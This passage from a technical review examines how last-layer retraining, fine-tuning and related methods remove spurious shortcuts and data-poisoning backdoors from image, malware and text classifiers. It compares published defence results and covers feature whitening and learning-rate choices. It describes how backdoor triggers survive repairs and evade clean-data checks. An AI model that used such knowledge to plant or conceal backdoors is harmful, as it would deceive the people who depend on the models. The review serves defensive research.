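After last-layer retraining, attack success rates were even higher in the second test, on Windows programs from the EMBER collection, staying above 99% at all four poisoning rates. But this trigger consists of property values typical of harmless programs, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it can get up to 90% of the marked malware past a network that never trained on poisoned data. Most of the remaining attack success may therefore come from an ordinary weakness of the classifier, which removing the backdoor wouldn't fix. The Android test is fairer because its trigger had almost no effect on a clean network.

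PBP, the paper's own method, works in two stages. It first trains a new network on clean data while making the average and spread of activity in each layer match those of the poisoned network. It marks the neurons with the largest gradients during this training as suspect. In the second stage, it adds random noise to the poisoned network's weights and tunes all layers on clean data, reversing the direction of the updates for the suspect neurons on every other pass.

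This left attack success rates of 1 to 13% on the Android apps and 15 to 18% on the Windows programs. Clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points, mainly because the repaired networks flagged more harmless programs as malware. Further training on the Android data recovered about four fifths of that loss at the lowest poisoning rate and slightly less than half at the others, while attack success stayed below 9%.

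### How the repairs did in later comparisons

The largest comparison is the survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, in which Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) tested 16 defences against eight attacks. They ran 122,236 experiments with four kinds of network, three datasets and 2, 10 or 100 clean pictures per class. The defences included fine-pruning, ordinary fine-tuning and FST, but not last-layer retraining on its own.

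Most of the newer methods were no better overall than the two from 2018, fine-pruning and fine-tuning. The exceptions were two fine-tuning methods, FT-SAM and SAU, which train the network to withstand small changes to its weights or its input. They lowered attack success more reliably than ordinary fine-tuning but also reduced clean accuracy more. Typical attack success was slightly lower after FST than after ordinary fine-tuning, but FST was not better overall.

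Dunnett and colleagues also measured how often the repaired network gives a triggered picture its true class, which most defence papers leave out. A network may no longer mistake a stop sign with a sticker for a speed limit sign, yet still fail to recognise it as a stop sign. FST did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on this measure. That fits the sunglasses calculation, in which the trigger remained influential after the attack had stopped working, although the survey doesn't test that explanation.

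The survey used poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and for most methods the rate made little difference. Results varied much more with the type of attack, the dataset and the amount of clean data. The sharp change on CIFAR-10 concerned last-layer retraining and plain fine-tuning, so the two findings are compatible. Together they mean that low poisoning rates aren't equally hard for every defence.

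Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, retested FST and fine-pruning at a poisoning rate of 10%. Like Min and colleagues, they used FST on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and three of the attacks appear in both papers. One of these, WaNet, slightly warps the image.

| Attack | Attack success after FST, 2023 | Attack success after FST, 2025 | Attack success after fine-pruning, 2025 |
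|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 0.3% | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.8% |

The six attacks in the 2025 test still succeeded 39.9% of the time on average after FST and 19.6% after fine-pruning. FST did worse than in 2023 even though Iwahana and colleagues gave the defender more clean data, 5% of the training set instead of 2%. FST lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points in their test, so it may have changed these networks less than in the original experiments. On traffic signs, however, it lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points and the BadNet attack still succeeded every time. The near-zero figures in the 2023 paper are therefore a poor guide to the results others would get with FST.

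None of the eight defences that Iwahana and colleagues compare with their own retrains only the last layer. Their method is still relevant to it, because it starts from the same features and supplies what clean data lack. For each class k, it looks for the smallest shift s that would make the existing last layer put every clean picture in that class:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j)·(φ(x) + s) ≥ 0 for every clean picture x and every other class j

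Here w_k and w_j are the last layer's weights for the two classes, and the formula leaves out the bias. Backdoor training tends to make the attacker's class easy to reach, so its shift is unusually short. In all the reported attacks, the attacker's class had the shortest shift.

They then tune the network on the clean pictures, both with their ordinary features and with s added, using the correct label in each case. The shifted features stand in for triggered pictures, so this tuning penalises the network for following the trigger. Average attack success fell to 2.4% on both CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, though BadNet still succeeded 10.9% of the time on CIFAR-10.

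Like the patches pasted into the skin-lesion data, these made-up examples pair the unwanted clue with labels it doesn't normally accompany. One could also use them to refit a last layer on frozen features. That should work best if the trigger shifts the features of all pictures by about the same amount in the same direction, since the new layer could then ignore that direction. It would help little if the features of pictures with the trigger land among those of the target class's clean examples.

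## Giving the last layer different features to read

A retrained last layer can fail because the frozen features lack the information it needs, or because the fit doesn't use information the features contain. These two causes can't be distinguished by accuracy after retraining alone. Researchers have separated them by applying the same fitting procedure to different features, and by rescaling the same features before the fit.

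### Last-layer retraining as a measuring instrument

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to compare feature extractors. They trained whole networks in several ways, applied DFR to each and compared the worst-group accuracies. A specialised method such as Group DRO should keep its lead over standard training after DFR if it produces better features, but lose it if it only produces better last-layer weights.

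In the table, FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of buildings and land use, grouped by world region. CivilComments is the simplified version with four groups. Training for Group DRO stopped early, at its best validation score.

| Benchmark | Standard training, own last layer | Standard training, after DFR | Group DRO, own last layer | Group DRO, after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
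| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| FMoW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |

Group DRO starts with a lead of 22 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. After the refit, it is slightly behind on Waterbirds and CivilComments and at most 1.7 points ahead elsewhere. Nearly all of its advantage was therefore in the last layer. (On FMoW, both networks gain about ten points partly because the refit uses pictures from the same years as the test, while the training pictures are older.)

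Training for too long also seems to harm the last layer's weights more than the features. On CelebA, networks trained with the classes sampled equally often scored 76.8% with early stopping and 46.1% without it, the same kind of collapse that LaBonte and colleagues later studied. After DFR, the two networks scored 89.6% and 88.3%.

DFR isn't a precise enough test of features to settle differences of a point or two. On CivilComments, Group DRO's original last layer reached 80.4% accuracy, but retraining it with DFR on the same features lowered this to 77.3%. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that DFR may miss the best linear classifier. A low score after DFR therefore doesn't prove that the features lack the information, although a high score does prove that they contain it.

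### How much depends on pretraining

The choice of pretrained network mattered more than the choice of training method. ConvNeXt Large, a modern convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after standard training and DFR. A variant with slightly different pretraining scored 94.0% on Waterbirds before training on any of the benchmark's images and 94.3% afterwards.

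The result was different for text. With BERT's pretrained features alone, DFR reached 37.4% on MultiNLI, where guessing among the three classes gives 33%. Training the pretrained BERT on MultiNLI raised this to 73.8%. A BERT trained on MultiNLI from random weights reached only 45.4%, so the network needed both pretraining and training on the benchmark.

Izmailov and colleagues also fitted last layers to predict the shortcut, which on MultiNLI is the presence of a negation word. Worst-group accuracy on this task was 94.9% for BERT without pretraining and 83.6% for pretrained BERT. The network without pretraining had learned to detect negation words very well but had learned little about how the sentences relate.

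Among dozens of image networks, those with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to score higher after DFR on Waterbirds, CelebA and FMoW. These networks varied widely in quality, so the trend is compatible with the differences that *LeVLJEPA* reports between equally accurate networks.

### Selecting features from every layer

DFR reads only the features just before the last layer, and a network may discard useful information before that point. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore let the classifier read features from every layer. Their method has four steps:

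1. Train the whole network on the skewed data in the standard way.
2. Join the features of all layers into one long list and fit a linear classifier to it on group-balanced validation data.
3. Score each feature by the size of its weights and keep only a top percentage.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to the selected features, again on balanced validation data.

Step 2 uses a penalty called the group lasso. If feature i has weights w_i1, …, w_iK for the K classes, its score is

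s_i = √(w_i1² + … + w_iK²)

and the penalty is proportional to the sum of these scores. For instance, a feature with weights of 0.3 and −0.4 has a score of 0.5. Because the penalty treats all the weights of a feature as one block, it tends to push a weak feature's weights to zero together, which removes the feature from every class at once.

| Dataset | DFR, worst group | All-layer version, worst group |
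|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |

The drop of 1.9 points on Waterbirds is several times the reported spread between runs, although Hameed and colleagues describe the results as very close. The gain on HAM10000 is about as large as the spread, so it could be due to chance.

The CelebA gain could also be due to different training settings. The network for the all-layer version trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 6, and its new classifier trained for 300 passes instead of 50, at five times the learning rate. Ordinary DFR had reached 88.3% and 89.4% on CelebA in the two 2022 studies, so the all-layer version did no better than a well-tuned last layer.

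Most of the selected features came from the later layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features using unbalanced data, more of them came from early layers, perhaps because the shortcut is easy to read there.

### Reading one earlier layer

Uselis and Oh (2025) give clearer evidence that earlier layers can help in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*. They froze trained networks and fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer. MultiCelebA is a version of the portrait task with several shortcuts at once.

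| Benchmark | Data for the fit | Final features, worst group | Best earlier layer, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Validation data | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Waterbirds | Skewed training data | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | Skewed training data | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | Skewed training data | 20.8% | 46.0% |

On Waterbirds, the final features work as well as any others when suitable data is available for retraining, but features from earlier layers work much better when there is only the skewed training data. On MultiCelebA, features from an earlier layer were about six points better even when retraining used the whole validation set, so having several shortcuts at once seems to make the final features less useful.

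To find out why, Uselis and Oh compared new examples with old ones from the same group at different layers. They divided the average squared distance between new and old examples by the average squared distance among the old ones. A ratio of 1 means that new examples are about as far from the old ones as the old ones are from each other. On both portrait tasks, the ratio for rare groups was further from 1 in the final features than in earlier layers.

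This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation of why refitting on training data gave poor results. Earlier layers are apparently less affected by the extractor's memorisation of rare examples. Choosing the best layer still required validation data in which the shortcut was weaker, and on these benchmarks it also required group labels.

### Whitening the features

Whitening keeps the final features but changes their scale before the fit. Holstege and colleagues start from the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. It can be written as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are directions at right angles to one another and the diagonal of Λ holds the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along them. After subtracting the mean from the features x, whitening replaces them with

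z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ x

After whitening, every direction has a variance of 1, and no two directions are correlated. If v_k is the weight on the rescaled direction k, a penalty on squared weights adds v_k²/λ_k for that direction before whitening and v_k² afterwards. Whitening therefore removes the smaller penalty that high-variance directions had.

In the bird example from the first section, suppose that the core feature c and the background feature s match in 95% of pictures and that the two classes are equally common. The two directions are then c + s, with a variance of 1.9, and c − s, with a variance of 0.1. The whitened features are

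z₁ = (c + s)/1.95 and z₂ = (c − s)/0.45

Whitening moves a waterbird on water from (1, 1) to about (1.03, 0), and a waterbird on land, the rare picture, from (1, −1) to about (0, 4.47). Both started equally far from the centre, but the rare picture is now more than four times as far out as the common one, so a small weight is enough to classify it.

Now let m be label times score for a matching picture and d the same for a mismatched one. The sum of squared weights is

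- before whitening: 0.5m² + 0.5d²
- after whitening: 0.95m² + 0.05d²

In both cases, mismatched pictures make up only 5% of the average loss. Before whitening, a good score on them incurs half of the penalty, so the fit leaves that score low. After whitening, it incurs 5%, and the best solution has m = d. With the earlier penalty strength of 0.1, the weights on c and s are 1.18 and 0, compared with 0.91 and 0.69 without whitening. The skewed data now give the same classifier as balanced data did. Standardising would have changed nothing, because c and s already have a variance of 1.

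Real core features are noisy, so the classifier still relies partly on the shortcut after whitening. Holstege and colleagues derive the limiting weights for their model with many noise features. With the low noise they used, the shortcut contributes about 0.02 to the score and the core feature 0.97. If the noise in both features is ten times as large, their formula gives 0.24 for the shortcut and 0.40 for the core feature. Whitening stops the fit from favouring a feature for its size, but a shortcut that helps predict the training labels keeps some weight.

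On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a last layer fitted on skewed training data by 13.5 points compared with unprocessed features and 23.6 points compared with standardised ones. It also helped on CelebA, but made no clear difference on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a large-variance feature, and that the classifier may need them to judge how two sentences relate.

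Adding whitening to DFR and AFR helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two benchmarks. The Waterbirds gain may depend on scarce data, because this study's validation set had only 13 waterbirds on land, compared with the usual 133.

Whitening can also work badly when there are about as many examples as features. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and dividing by a tiny number turns their noise into large features. Holstege and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply at that point in simulations. In their main experiments, they adjusted the estimated variances to limit the problem.

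### Which layers to retrain

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, changed the features themselves. They tuned one block of layers at a time on a small set of examples from the new conditions and kept the rest of the network frozen. The best block depended on what had changed:

| What changed | Dataset | No tuning | All layers tuned | Best block tuned | Best block |
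|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur and similar damage | CIFAR-C | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| Noise, blur and similar damage | ImageNet-C | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First |
| New subtypes within each class | Living-17 | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle |
| New subtypes within each class | Entity-30 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle |
| Labels swapped between classes | CIFAR-Flip | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
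| Shortcut no longer matches the label | Waterbirds | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| Shortcut no longer matches the label | CelebA | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

(The paper calls these average accuracies, but the untuned figures for Waterbirds and CelebA look like worst-group accuracies. On balanced groups, a network that classifies the two common groups correctly would average at least 50%.)

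A proof for two-layer networks shows that the right layer to retrain depends on whether the inputs or the targets changed. If every input is multiplied by an invertible matrix A, the first layer can undo the change by multiplying by A⁻¹, but retraining only the last layer may not work. For example, if each feature is max(0, b·x) and all features were positive on the original inputs, replacing x with −x makes them all zero, so no last-layer weights can recover the label. If the inputs stay the same and every target value y becomes ty, multiplying the last layer's weights by t is enough.

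The results for natural changes were less clear. On Camelyon17, which tests tissue images from a new hospital, the network scored 86.2% without tuning, 90.1% after tuning the last layer and 95.6% after tuning the first. But when Lee and colleagues switched the optimiser to AdamW, the untuned network already scored 96.2%, and the choice of layer made little difference.

Later work mostly agrees about the last layer. Qiu and colleagues relied on this kind of result when they designed AFR, and added that a layer with so few parameters needs little data. Uselis and Oh found no advantage for earlier layers on Waterbirds when they fitted on validation data. On damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, earlier layers had an advantage of 6.3 points for a ResNet but only 1.3 points for a vision transformer. Their MultiCelebA result is an exception, because the last layer was not the best place to fit a classifier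 even though the change there concerns shortcuts.

The rule also assumes retraining data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label, as in the balanced sets of Lee and colleagues. With only clean data, changing the feature extractor through CBFT or feature shift tuning worked better against added boxes and rare triggers.

### Where the fault lies

Fixing a network by tuning one layer doesn't always show that the fault was in that layer. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the weights in one part of a CIFAR-10 network and then tuning one part at a time. When the noise was in the last layer, tuning that layer restored accuracy to 91.8%, but tuning the block before it worked equally well, at 92.0%. When the noise was in that earlier block, tuning the last layer reached only 62.0%. Success with the last layer alone is therefore more informative, because it shows that the frozen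 features were usable.

By that test, the main fault on Waterbirds and CelebA after standard training is in the last-layer weights. The whitening results support this, since whitening adds no information about the picture. When only the training data are available, the gains from earlier layers suggest a second fault, which is that memorised examples have distorted the final features. For damaged pictures and MultiCelebA, the final features seem to have lost information that earlier layers keep. The all-layer results don't show where the fault is, because the two networks in the CelebA comparison were trained differently. For the BERT without pretraining, the most likely fault is that the network never learned the task well, so changing the layer or scale can't help much.

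## Choosing the learning rate, the penalty and the amount of data

A poor fit can waste good frozen features, so the settings of the refit matter. The main experiments used very different ones:

| Experiment | Starting weights | Retraining examples | Features | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues, Waterbirds | New | About 500 | 2,048 | None, because a solver sets its own steps |
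| Kirichenko and colleagues, stylised ImageNet | New | 1.2 or 2.4 million | 2,048 | 1 |
| Lubana and colleagues, boxes | New | 2,500 | 512 | 30, falling to 0 |
| Min and colleagues, backdoors | Old | 1,000 | 512 | 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Hill and colleagues, Waterbirds | New | Up to 959 | 2,048 | 0.01, constant |

The highest learning rate is 3,000 times the lowest. The rates are hard to compare directly because their effect depends on the size of the features and on momentum, a common setting that adds a share of the previous step to each new one. With a momentum of 0.9, each gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would without momentum.

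### Where the rate of 30 comes from

Lubana and colleagues use a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly from its starting value to zero, and cite Kirichenko and colleagues, among others, for it. But Kirichenko and colleagues started their cosine schedule at 0.2 and used it only to compare ways of sampling the data. They used a rate of 1 for their ImageNet experiments, so the learning rate of 30 doesn't come from DFR.

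It likely comes from a standard test for networks trained without labels, in which researchers freeze the network and fit a linear classifier to its features. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) introduced one such network, MoCo, which learns by matching altered versions of the same picture. The researchers searched a grid of settings for the linear classifier, and a starting learning rate of 30 with no penalty worked best over 100 passes through the data. MoCo itself had trained with a starting rate of 0.03, a thousandth of that. The researchers took the high rate as a sign that MoCo's features could differ greatly in size from those of a network trained with labels.

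*CO2* (2020), which used a rate of 15 for the same kind of test, attributes the difference to the fact that this type of training scales the network's outputs to a fixed length and the features end up small. *UniMoCo* (2021) kept the rate of 30 even for a network trained on all the ImageNet labels with a MoCo-style loss, and the classifier reached 76.4% on ImageNet. The high rate therefore seems related to the type of loss, not the absence of labels.

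Other papers on frozen features used much lower rates. *Compressive Visual Representations* (2021) tried five values from 0.05 to 0.4 and kept the one that did best on validation data. *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) used a rate of 30 on ImageNet, but for most of its smaller datasets it switched to a solver that, like DFR's, has no learning rate.

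The network in the box experiment was trained on labels, so the reason for MoCo's high learning rate doesn't apply to it. Lubana and colleagues don't describe a search over the last layer's learning rate.

### Why frozen features allow large steps

People usually give the last layer a much higher learning rate than the rest of the network. Min and colleagues tuned whole networks at 0.01 to 0.03, and Lubana and colleagues at 0.001 and 0.01. *CO2* used 0.01 for the trained layers and 1.0 for a new classifier in the same run.

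A large update to the earlier layers changes the features of every input, including inputs unlike anything in the retraining set. A few thousand pictures are not enough to relearn what the network learned from a much larger collection. Lubana and colleagues describe tuning a whole network at a high learning rate as essentially the same as training it from scratch.

With frozen features, a bad step spoils only the last layer's weights, and later steps can repair them because the loss is convex. Suppose the only feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in 75% of examples. The best weight is ln 3, or about 1.10. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 20, the weight moves to 5.0, 0.13, 4.5, −0.31 and 6.2, and never settles. Lowering the rate to 4 after that last step brings the weight to 1.10 in about ten steps.

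### A safe range for the learning rate

The curvature of the loss determines the largest safe step. For two classes, let p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) be the predicted probability of the positive class. The second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the score is p(1 − p), which is at most ¼.

Moving the weights a distance of 1 in direction u changes the score by u·φ, so the curvature of the loss in that direction is p(1 − p)(u·φ)². If every feature vector φ has length at most R, the curvature is at most R²/4 for each example, and therefore also for the average over examples.

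For any loss whose curvature never exceeds L, a step of size η along the gradient g satisfies

new loss ≤ old loss − η(1 − ηL/2)‖g‖²

The loss is sure to fall if ηL/2 is below 1. Putting in L = R²/4 gives

η < 8/R²

In the example above, R² is 1, so rates below 8 are safe, which fits the results at 4 and 20. The limit rises to 80 when R² is 0.1 and falls to about 0.016 when R² is 512. An R² of 512 is typical of a ResNet-18 with standardised features, since each of its 512 features adds 1 to the squared length on average. The formula guarantees that a rate of 0.01 is safe for R² up to 800, but a rate of 30 is guaranteed to be safe only for R² below 0.27.

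A learning rate doesn't carry over from one feature extractor to another. If every feature becomes ten times as large, getting the same sequence of predictions requires dividing the learning rate by 100, so a rate of 30 on one network can be equivalent to 0.3 on another. Penalties don't carry over either, since the same change requires multiplying a penalty on squared weights by 100 and an L1 penalty by 10.

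Three details affect the limit in practice:

- **The bias.** It acts as an extra feature that always equals 1, so it adds 1 to R². With R² = 0.1, this lowers the guaranteed limit from 80 to about 7.
- **Correlation between features.** The bound assumes that all feature lists point the same way. When each step uses all the data, only the average of (u·φ)² in the direction where it is largest matters. For standardised features with no correlation, this average is 1, so the limit is 8 however many features there are. Whitening therefore makes the learning rate easier to choose.
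- **The number of classes.** With more than two classes, the guaranteed limit is 4/R². But while a new layer still spreads its predictions evenly over K classes, the curvature is at most R²/K, and steps of up to about 2K/R² still lower the loss. For 1,000 classes, that is 500 times the guaranteed limit.

The last two points may explain how Kirichenko and colleagues could use a learning rate of 1 on 2,048 standardised features, when even the two-class formula guarantees only rates up to 0.004. The last point is also a reason not to reuse MoCo's rate on a ten-class task, since that rate comes from a task with 1,000 classes.

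If the 512 features in the box experiment had a typical size of 0.1, R² would be about 5 and the guaranteed limit on the learning rate for ten classes would be about 0.8. The cosine schedule would bring the rate below that limit only in the last ten of its 100 passes. The layer could still have settled by the end, because the schedule lowers the rate to zero. Fitting the same features with a solver would show whether the high rate affected the results.

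### Stopping early and starting from the old layer

If the learning rate is too low, training may stop long before the weights reach their final values. When the steps are small, the outcome depends almost entirely on T, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Hill and colleagues used a rate of 0.01 and as many passes as for standard training. If their batches held 32 pictures, this is about 3,000 steps on Waterbirds, so T is about 30.

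Take the toy bird classifier from the first section, trained from zero weights without a penalty on data in which 95% of the backgrounds match:

| T | Weight on the bird | Weight on the background | Background weight as a share of bird weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 88% |
| 30 | 2.53 | 1.46 | 58% |
| 15,000 | 8.78 | 1.47 | 17% |

The weight on the background levels off at ½ ln 19, about 1.47, while the weight on the bird keeps growing roughly in line with the logarithm of T. Longer training therefore reduces the shortcut's relative influence, but very slowly. Hill and colleagues measured the same slow approach to the maximum margin in real networks. If the bird feature were noisy, the background would keep some influence however long training ran.

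In this example, a new layer that starts from zero and is trained on balanced data never gives the background any weight, so stopping early does no harm. The old layer starts with weights of 1 and 2 and keeps misclassifying the mismatched pictures until T reaches 1.63, which takes six steps at a learning rate of 0.3 and about 1,630 steps at 0.001. At T = 30, its weights are 3.58 and 0.32.

DFR trains the last layer with a solver that runs until it reaches the minimum, so there is no learning rate, schedule or stopping point to choose. With a penalty on squared weights there is only one minimum, so the starting weights don't matter either.

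With gradient descent, the learning rate also determines how fast a penalty shrinks a leftover trigger weight that has no effect on clean data. *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* used a learning rate of 30 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Without momentum, each step with these settings would multiply such a weight by 0.997, so a trigger weight of 5 would drop to 0.25 after 1,000 steps. At a rate of 0.3, which is in the range Min and colleagues used, the same decay would reduce it only to 4.85 in as many steps.

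### Keeping the frozen layers frozen

A network's features can change even when its weights are frozen. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using a mean and a variance. In training mode, these layers compute both from the current batch and also update the running averages that the network will use later, even if no weight changes.

By default, PyTorch's batch normalisation layers replace a tenth of each running average with every batch. About 90% of the old value is gone after 22 batches, which is just over two passes through 2,500 pictures in batches of 256. The last layer is then fitted to features that change during training, and any effect on a shortcut or backdoor may come from the changed statistics instead of the new weights. *CO2* and *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* explicitly froze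 the batch normalisation layers as well.

Kirichenko and colleagues avoided the problem by computing the features once and fitting the last layer to the saved values. This is also the main reason the method is fast. A ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiplications to process a picture, while a last layer with 1,000 classes needs about 2 million, so one pass over the saved features takes roughly a two-thousandth of the arithmetic of rerunning the network. The features of 1.2 million pictures fill about 10 gigabytes.

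The MoCo test crops and flips the pictures differently in every pass, so it can't save features this way and has to run the frozen network 100 times. Random cropping and flipping give the last layer more varied examples, which might help when the retraining set is small. Saving the features of a few altered copies of each picture could keep most of the speed.

Tuning DFR also takes little compute, because trying another penalty only requires solving another small logistic regression. Methods such as Group DRO have to retrain the whole network for each setting.

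### The penalty and the number of examples

DFR fits 2,048 weights to only about 500 bird pictures, so many different sets of weights fit the pictures perfectly, and the L1 penalty determines which set DFR ends up with. Removing the penalty lowered DFR's worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

Kirichenko and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty from seven values of a parameter C: 1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01. In scikit-learn, the software they used, the fit minimises

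sum of absolute weights + C · (sum of the losses over all n examples)

so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Dividing by C·n shows that the penalty has a strength of 1/(C·n) relative to the average loss. The final Waterbirds fit uses about 532 examples, twice as many as the fits that select C, so the same C then gives half the relative penalty. Larger datasets usually need a weaker penalty, so this may do no harm, but anyone who copies a value of C to a retraining set of another size is changing the penalty.

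Kirichenko and colleagues also had to tune the relative weight of the two classes when they retrained on images the network had already seen. They tried 13 pairs of class weights, with ratios of up to 1,000 to 1 in either direction.

With far more examples than features, the penalty matters less. Kirichenko and colleagues used none for the 1.2 million stylised pictures. For the 45,000 ImageNet-9 pictures, they used a penalty on squared weights with a coefficient of 100, a learning rate of 1 and 1,000 steps on the full dataset. (They write the loss as a sum over all examples. Taken literally, the penalty would then multiply the weights by −99 at every step and the fit would explode. They probably divided everything by the number of examples, which gives a coefficient of about 0.002.)

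The smallest group sets the size of every balanced draw, so the total number of held-out examples is a poor guide to how much data DFR can use. The validation-set group sizes below come from Hill and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Validation examples | Smallest group | Examples in a balanced draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 133 | 532 |
| CelebA | 19,867 | 182 | 728 |
| MultiNLI | 82,462 | 613 | 3,678 |
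| CivilComments, four groups | 45,180 | 2,111 | 8,444 |

On CelebA, a balanced draw contains less than 4% of the portraits. The number of blond men, the smallest group, limits its size, so more portraits of women who aren't blond would not enlarge it. Each additional blond man adds four portraits, one from each group. Blond men make up 0.9% of the collection, so finding another 100 by random sampling would mean labelling about 11,000 portraits.

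When last-layer retraining fails to remove a backdoor, it is usually because the clean pictures don't contain the trigger, not because there are too few of them. Min and colleagues report that last-layer retraining failed at low poisoning rates with 1,000 clean pictures, while their feature shift tuning still worked with 50, about five per class.

### Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy

DFR selects C by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels and enough examples of the rarest group. On CelebA, half of the validation data contains only 91 blond men. If the true accuracy on this group is 88%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Two values of C whose measured accuracies differ by a point or two may therefore be equally good, although testing both on the same portraits cancels some of the noise.

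Most methods that claim to need no group labels for training still use them to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should train on them, not just tune with them. Their argument is convincing when there are hundreds of labelled examples. The earlier results for automatic feature reweighting suggest that a handful of labels is better used for tuning, since five labelled bird pictures were nearly enough for tuning but far too few for fitting DFR.

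Researchers sometimes choose a setting using a measure other than the one they hope to improve. For the stylised pictures, Kirichenko and colleagues chose a batch size of 10,000 over 1,000 or 100,000 because it gave the best accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Another batch size might have given a higher shape bias.

### Choosing settings without seeing the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and clean accuracy is a poor substitute. In the backdoor experiments at low poisoning rates, last-layer retraining kept clean accuracy 2.5 points higher than training the feature extractor with a frozen random last layer, but the attacks succeeded six times as often. A defender choosing by clean accuracy would pick last-layer retraining over the other method, and would prefer leaving the poisoned network alone to either.

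Choosing the repair with the lowest clean accuracy isn't reliable either. Fine-tuning the whole network after resetting its last layer gave higher clean accuracy and lower attack success than ordinary fine-tuning. Setting a limit on the loss of clean accuracy and taking the repair that comes closest to it wouldn't help, because a limit of 2.5 points selects ordinary fine-tuning, the worse of these two.

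Choosing a learning rate for whole-network tuning raises the same problem. Min and colleagues found that higher rates weakened the Blended attack slightly but reduced clean accuracy too much. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) report a similar trade-off for world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change after an action so that a controller can decide what to do. Moderate fine-tuning on clean data could preserve ordinary control but left the triggered failure intact, while aggressive tuning removed the failure only after substantially degrading ordinary control. Elsewhere in the paper, they are more pessimistic and write that the repairs weakened the attacker's control over the chosen action but that the trigger still disrupted the controller.

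The moderate setting would be the best choice if only clean performance mattered. Last-layer retraining has no equivalent of the aggressive setting. Once the learning rate is low enough for training to converge, raising it or adding passes over the data mostly brings the last layer closer to its minimum sooner, without changing the trigger's features.

The defender might get around this problem by planting a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the network, then choosing settings that remove it with an acceptable loss of clean accuracy. This would at least reveal settings too weak to remove any backdoor. It would not guarantee success against the real one, because the malware experiments showed that the same repair can work at one poisoning rate and fail at another.
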